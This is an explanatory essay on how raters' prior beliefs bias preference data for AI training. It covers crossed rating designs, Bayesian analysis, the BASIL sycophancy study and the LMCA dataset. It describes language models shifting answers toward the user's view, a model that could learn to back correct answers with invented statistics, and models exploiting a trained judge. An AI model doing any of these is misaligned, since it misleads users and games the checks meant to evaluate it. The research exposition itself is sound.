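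Suppose $\lambda = 1$, sound arguments have a quality of 5 and flawed ones have a quality of 4. Ignoring leniency and error, the ratings are:

| Argument | Believers | Disbelievers | Average with 80% believers | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, for the claim | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Sound, against the claim | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Flawed, for the claim | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Flawed, against the claim | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |

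In a pool where 80% believe the claim, the flawed argument for it scores 4.6 and the sound argument against it scores 4.4. If believers and disbelievers count equally, the sound argument scores one point higher.

The size of the majority matters as much as $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of the pool are believers, agreement adds $\lambda(2p - 1)$ to the average rating of an argument for the claim and subtracts the same amount from one against it. The flawed argument therefore wins when $2\lambda(2p - 1)$ is greater than the difference in quality, which is 1 here. With $\lambda = 1$, it wins once believers make up more than 75% of the pool. With $\lambda = 0.5$, even a pool made up entirely of believers would only produce a tie.

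Having arguments on both sides is what allows researchers to separate agreement from leniency. Suppose believers happen to be more generous raters and add 0.5 to everything. They then give the sound arguments 6.5 and 4.5, while disbelievers still give 4 and 6. Someone who had only the argument for the claim would see a gap of 2.5 points and put $\lambda$ at 1.25. With both arguments, the formula is

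$$\lambda = \frac{(6.5 - 4) - (4.5 - 6)}{4} = 1$$

The extra generosity appears in both brackets and cancels out.

The study needn't be very large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 100 independent ratings in each of these four cells would estimate $\lambda$ to within about 0.15. In practice, each person rates several arguments and each argument gets many ratings, so the ratings aren't independent and the study would need more people and more arguments.

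The model also lets researchers detect mistakes that believers and disbelievers share. Equal weighting corrects only for differences between the groups, so if both overlook an invented figure, the argument will keep a high estimated quality. The fact-checkers' verdict will then conflict with that estimate.

The additive form is a simplification. Evans and colleagues found that belief distorted judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones, which suggests letting $\lambda$ be larger for flawed arguments. Strength of belief may also matter, so a study could replace +1 and −1 with a scale based on each rater's stated probability.

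Because drafts A and B share a conclusion, the researchers would also need a second agreement term, for the premise, and arguments that combine each premise with each conclusion. For example, someone could argue for the charge because commuters will pay it, or against it because commuters will shop elsewhere. If raters who blame commuters prefer both arguments to equally good ones from other premises, they are rewarding the premise itself.

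Researchers could also give the crossed arguments to a reward model, and so keep agreement with the user apart from agreement with the raters. They would attach each argument to one prompt in which the user supports the claim and another in which the user opposes it. Suppose the scores for two equally good arguments are:

| Argument | User supports the claim | User opposes the claim |
|---|---|---|
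| For the claim | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Against the claim | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Matching the user is worth 0.3 either way, a tilt toward the user. Supporting the claim is worth 0.6 whatever the user thinks, the value the model predicts for raters with $\lambda = 1$ and 80% believers. This match doesn't prove that the raters caused the lean, since the reward model may have started with one. But if researchers trained three reward models on ratings from pools with 80%, 50% and 20% believers, and the lean came out near 0.6, 0 and −0.6, the raters' beliefs would be the obvious explanation.

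### When raters are right to favour agreement

It is tempting to call $\lambda$ the raters' bias, but a rater with good evidence for a claim is right to find arguments for it more plausible. Suppose a rater hears about a traffic survey and thinks it equally likely to be reliable or worthless. A reliable survey always gives the right answer, and a worthless one names commuters or locals at random. The rater is already 80% confident that commuters own most of the cars. If the survey agrees, the probability that it is reliable becomes

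$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

If the survey finds instead that the cars belong to locals, the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.2 and the answer is about 0.29. The rater should therefore consider the survey more than twice as likely to be reliable when it confirms their belief. A rater who is 80% confident that the cars belong to locals should consider the survey more reliable when it finds that they do. Both raters are reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, yet the crossed design would produce a large $\lambda$.

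In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), the psychologist Jonathan Koehler reported two studies in which people judged research reports to be of higher quality when the results agreed with their beliefs. In one, he gave science graduate students background material that led them to hold beliefs about fictitious issues, then had them evaluate research reports. In the other, he surveyed parapsychologists and sceptics about research on extrasensory perception. His Bayesian analysis indicated that the pattern could be defensible, but he also gave reasons against having scientists judge evidence this way.

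One of those reasons applies directly to preference training. Someone who marks down a study because its result is surprising, and then reports that the study was weak, is treating their own belief as a flaw in the study. A developer who collects hundreds of these ratings will count the same belief hundreds of times. Even if every rater reasons perfectly, the developer would do better to ask raters separately what they believe and how good they think the method is.

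Koehler also found that agreement affected overall judgments of quality more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. If that carries over to preference data, asking whether the number-plate count included weekends would produce a smaller $\lambda$ than asking which argument is better. But specific questions don't determine how much each fault should count, so they can't entirely replace an overall judgment.

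### Comparing a belief with what the evidence justifies

One way to separate bias from reasonable inference is to compare how much a person's beliefs changed with how much the evidence should have changed them. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do this in *BASIL* for language models that respond to a user's opinion. They start from the premise that an opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts toward the user isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

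Atwell and colleagues ask a model how probable an outcome is in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains evidence but nobody's opinion. In the second, an unspecified third party predicts the outcome, and in the third, the user does. If the model treats the prediction only as information, its estimate should shift by about the same amount whoever made the prediction. Any additional shift when the user made it is sycophancy. They acknowledge that this measure may understate sycophancy, because mentioning only one outside opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

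Their other measure tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The model states how probable the outcome $X$ is before the evidence, and how probable the evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to reach:

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

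For example, suppose a model assigns $X$ a probability of 0.5 before seeing the evidence, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.8 if $X$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, its probability for $X$ should then be 0.67. If it answers 0.70 when nobody gives an opinion, 0.74 when a third party predicts $X$ and 0.85 when the user does, the user effect is 0.85 − 0.74 = 0.11. The answer is also 0.18 away from 0.67 when the user predicts $X$, compared with 0.03 when nobody gives an opinion.

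Sycophancy can also reduce that distance. A model that reacts too little to evidence might give $X$ a probability of 0.55 when the user gives no opinion and 0.65 when the user predicts $X$. The second answer is nearly correct, but only because the shift toward the user's view offset the model's underreaction to the evidence.

Atwell and colleagues tested several models on predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. They found shifts toward the user's view in all three tasks, and most models that already overreacted to evidence made significantly larger Bayesian errors under the user's influence. They also trained models with a version of DPO in which the preferred answer is the one closer to the model's own Bayesian probability, which reduced both sycophancy and Bayesian error. Because no rater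 compares the answers, raters' beliefs can't affect which one is preferred.

However, consistency is a weaker standard than truth. A model that treats it as certain that commuters cause the jams, and treats every survey that disagrees as faulty, can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and stay wrong. *BASIL* also measures how models respond to users, so it doesn't estimate $\lambda$ for the people who supply training comparisons. The same approach could work for an AI rater. Researchers would ask it how probable the claim is and how often a reliable and a worthless survey would report each result, then calculate how much more reliable it should rate a survey that agrees with it. Any further difference in its ratings would need another explanation. Human raters could answer the same questions, but many people find such probabilities hard to state.

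### Assigning background evidence at random

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling the evidence that raters start with. They could describe an unfamiliar city and show half the raters a count in which 70% of the cars belong to commuters, and the other half a count in which 70% belong to locals. Assigning the counts at random should make the two groups alike in politics, driving habits and everything else that normally goes with an opinion on traffic. Both groups then rate the same arguments. Koehler's study of graduate students used this basic design, and Zahraei and colleagues did something similar with AI raters, training them on praise or criticism of the invented Dr Anvik.

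If $\lambda$ is 0.4 with the assigned counts, that value mostly reflects inference from evidence, though people may also grow attached to a belief they have only just formed. The researchers could compare it with $\lambda$ for raters with equally confident views about their own city. If that is 1.0, the additional 0.6 could come from loyalty, self-interest or a wish to be consistent. It could also come from real knowledge, since people who have lived in a city for years know more about it than they could learn from one count.

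The researchers could also show long-standing believers and disbelievers the same thorough traffic count before either group rates anything. The gap between the groups should shrink if they disagreed because they had seen different evidence. If it hardly shrinks, and neither group can name a fault in the count, bias becomes a better explanation.

Researchers can use invented counts for a fictional city if they tell all participants afterwards. For a real city, they should use real counts from different streets or times of day, because participants might otherwise leave with false beliefs about a policy they can vote on.

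### Whether an argument brings belief closer to the truth

Researchers measure persuasion by how far people's beliefs move toward or away from an argument's conclusion. When the answer is known, they can also measure whether people end up closer to it. One such measure is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. People minimise their expected score by stating exactly what they believe, so paying them for low scores rewards honest answers.

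Suppose an argument raises a shopkeeper's confidence in a claim from 0.6 to 0.8. If the claim is true, the squared error falls by 0.12, from $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the claim is false, it rises by 0.28, from $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The shift adds more than twice as much error when the claim is false as it removes when the claim is true, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

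A model that persuades equally well whether or not a claim is true can leave its audience worse informed. If half of the claims it argues for are true, and it always moves people's belief in a claim from 0.6 to 0.8, their average squared error rises by 0.08. This audience becomes less accurate overall, even though half of the people moved the right way.

Sometimes the truth isn't known but the evidence supports a particular probability, $t$. If belief moves up from $a$ to $b$, the expected change in squared error is

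$$(b - a)(a + b - 2t)$$

This is negative whenever $t$ is above the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, which means the error is expected to fall. Moving the shopkeeper's confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 is an improvement if the evidence supports a confidence above 0.7. If the evidence supports 0.65, some increase was justified, but the argument raised the shopkeeper's confidence too far.

Researchers should calculate the change in squared error for each person before averaging. If one person moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on a true claim and another moves from 0.5 to 0.1, the average belief stays at 0.5 even though both people's beliefs changed. Squared error improves by 0.24 for the first person and worsens by 0.56 for the second.

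They should also measure beliefs about the premises as well as the conclusion. Suppose the charge would help the shops, and Draft A raises a shopkeeper's confidence in that from 0.4 to 0.7. The squared error falls by 0.27. But suppose Draft A also raises the shopkeeper's confidence that commuters own most of the cars from 0.90 to 0.95, when they own only a minority. The squared error for that belief rises by about 0.09. A developer who measured only belief in the conclusion would reward the draft and miss the false belief it had reinforced.

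For the same reason, squared error can't replace the checks on claims and inferences. A model trained only to bring people closer to known answers could learn to support correct answers with invented statistics. Nothing would then stop it from inventing them on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### Rating arguments when the answer is disputed

Some questions, such as whether cities have a right to charge for roads, cannot be settled by measurement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, present a dataset for such questions called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which covers philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI, among other topics. Each item pairs a position, which may be one line or a long essay, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts rate how good the critique is.

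By August 2026, the dataset had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues used it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) to check whether training models to avoid risk had affected their reasoning, and found little change.

The case for rating critiques is that people can often judge whether an argument weakens a position without agreeing on whether the position is right. Someone who supports the congestion charge and someone who opposes it can both see that "locals will pay little" doesn't follow from "most of the cars belong to commuters". Context helps raters see what the critique has to rebut. A critique adds nothing if it merely repeats an objection already answered in the position, but a rater who saw only the critique couldn't know that.

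Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the part under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes that part |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is correct |
| Clarity | Whether a reader can work out what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
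| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. For example, an objection that locals who drive daily will pay the full charge might score 1.0 for centrality and 0.9 for strength against Draft A, giving a product of 0.9. A complaint that the draft misspells a street name might be entirely correct, but its centrality would be close to zero. The rubric therefore distinguishes a critique's correctness from its force, as the crossed design does by checking claims and inferences separately. It also gives no credit for strength to appeals to authority, such as the claim that most philosophers disagree.

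### How the experts check one another

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Some also have a rating from at least one other researcher, who first scored them without seeing hers. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, an early announcement by the team, reports that each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Wen and colleagues, by comparison, gave their judges three minutes to check an answer against a long passage.

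For about 50 critiques, four to six people gave independent ratings and then met for seven to eight hours in total to discuss their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a reason, never just because others disagreed. The dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so other researchers can see how much the raters converged, but not how much of that came from better understanding and how much from social pressure, despite the instructions.

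Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion usually reduced them. In one encouraging case, raters agreed closely on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views on its conclusion. This is consistent with a $\lambda$ near zero, but one case can't establish that.

In another case, however, judging the argument instead of the conclusion didn't remove the influence of belief. The position being critiqued was that poverty doesn't limit people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government had removed theirs at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and discussion didn't resolve the difference. The critique works only if the reader finds the comparison intuitively compelling,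 and people's intuitions about such cases are closely connected with the conclusions they already hold.

### How well models match the experts

A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026, the best models were well below that level, but the researchers loosely expected them to approach it in about a year.

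LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a decision-theory test and a consistency test. The consistency test checks, for example, that a model never assigns two claims together a higher probability than either one alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, greatly overrated some bad critiques before any training on the experts' ratings. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of 58 model-written critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or below, and to 10% of 42 equally bad critiques by people. One explanation is that the model gave higher scores to fluent, confident writing. Another is that the dataset's makers had used AI judges to filter the model-written critiques, so the bad ones that remained were partly those that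 AI judges tend to rate highly.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred expert ratings eliminated these very high scores and closed about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge. The gains persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. They see the method as a step toward reward models for arguments without checkable answers, and expect models trained against such a judge to exploit its weaknesses.

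### A few like-minded raters

A judge trained on LMCA mainly learns how one careful person rates arguments. The people who checked her ratings come from a small circle of researchers with similar interests, and several of them helped build the dataset. They probably have much better judgment about decision theory than a random group of crowdworkers, but they may also share assumptions that neither they nor their colleagues think to question.

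Agreement among the experts can't rule this out. In the rating example, six believers would all give the sound argument for the claim 6, the flawed argument for it 5 and the sound argument against it 4. They would agree perfectly and still rate the flawed argument above the sound one against the claim. A model that reproduced their ratings exactly would get the highest possible score and have the same fault. The estimated ceiling of 85 is therefore a limit on how well a model can match these experts, who could all be wrong about the same argument.

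The crossed design could test whether raters' agreement with a conclusion affects how they rate the argument for it. The researchers could record how confident raters are in each position before showing them any critiques, and recruit equally skilled people who hold the opposite view. They would also need critiques of opposing positions, such as one against a right to charge for roads and one against a right to drive on them for free, so that each rater agreed with some conclusions and disagreed with others. If both groups gave similar ratings, the case for judging arguments separately from conclusions would be considerably stronger. If the ratings differed, the explanations that raters already write would help show whether the groups had read the argument differently, relied on different evidence or simply favoured their own side.
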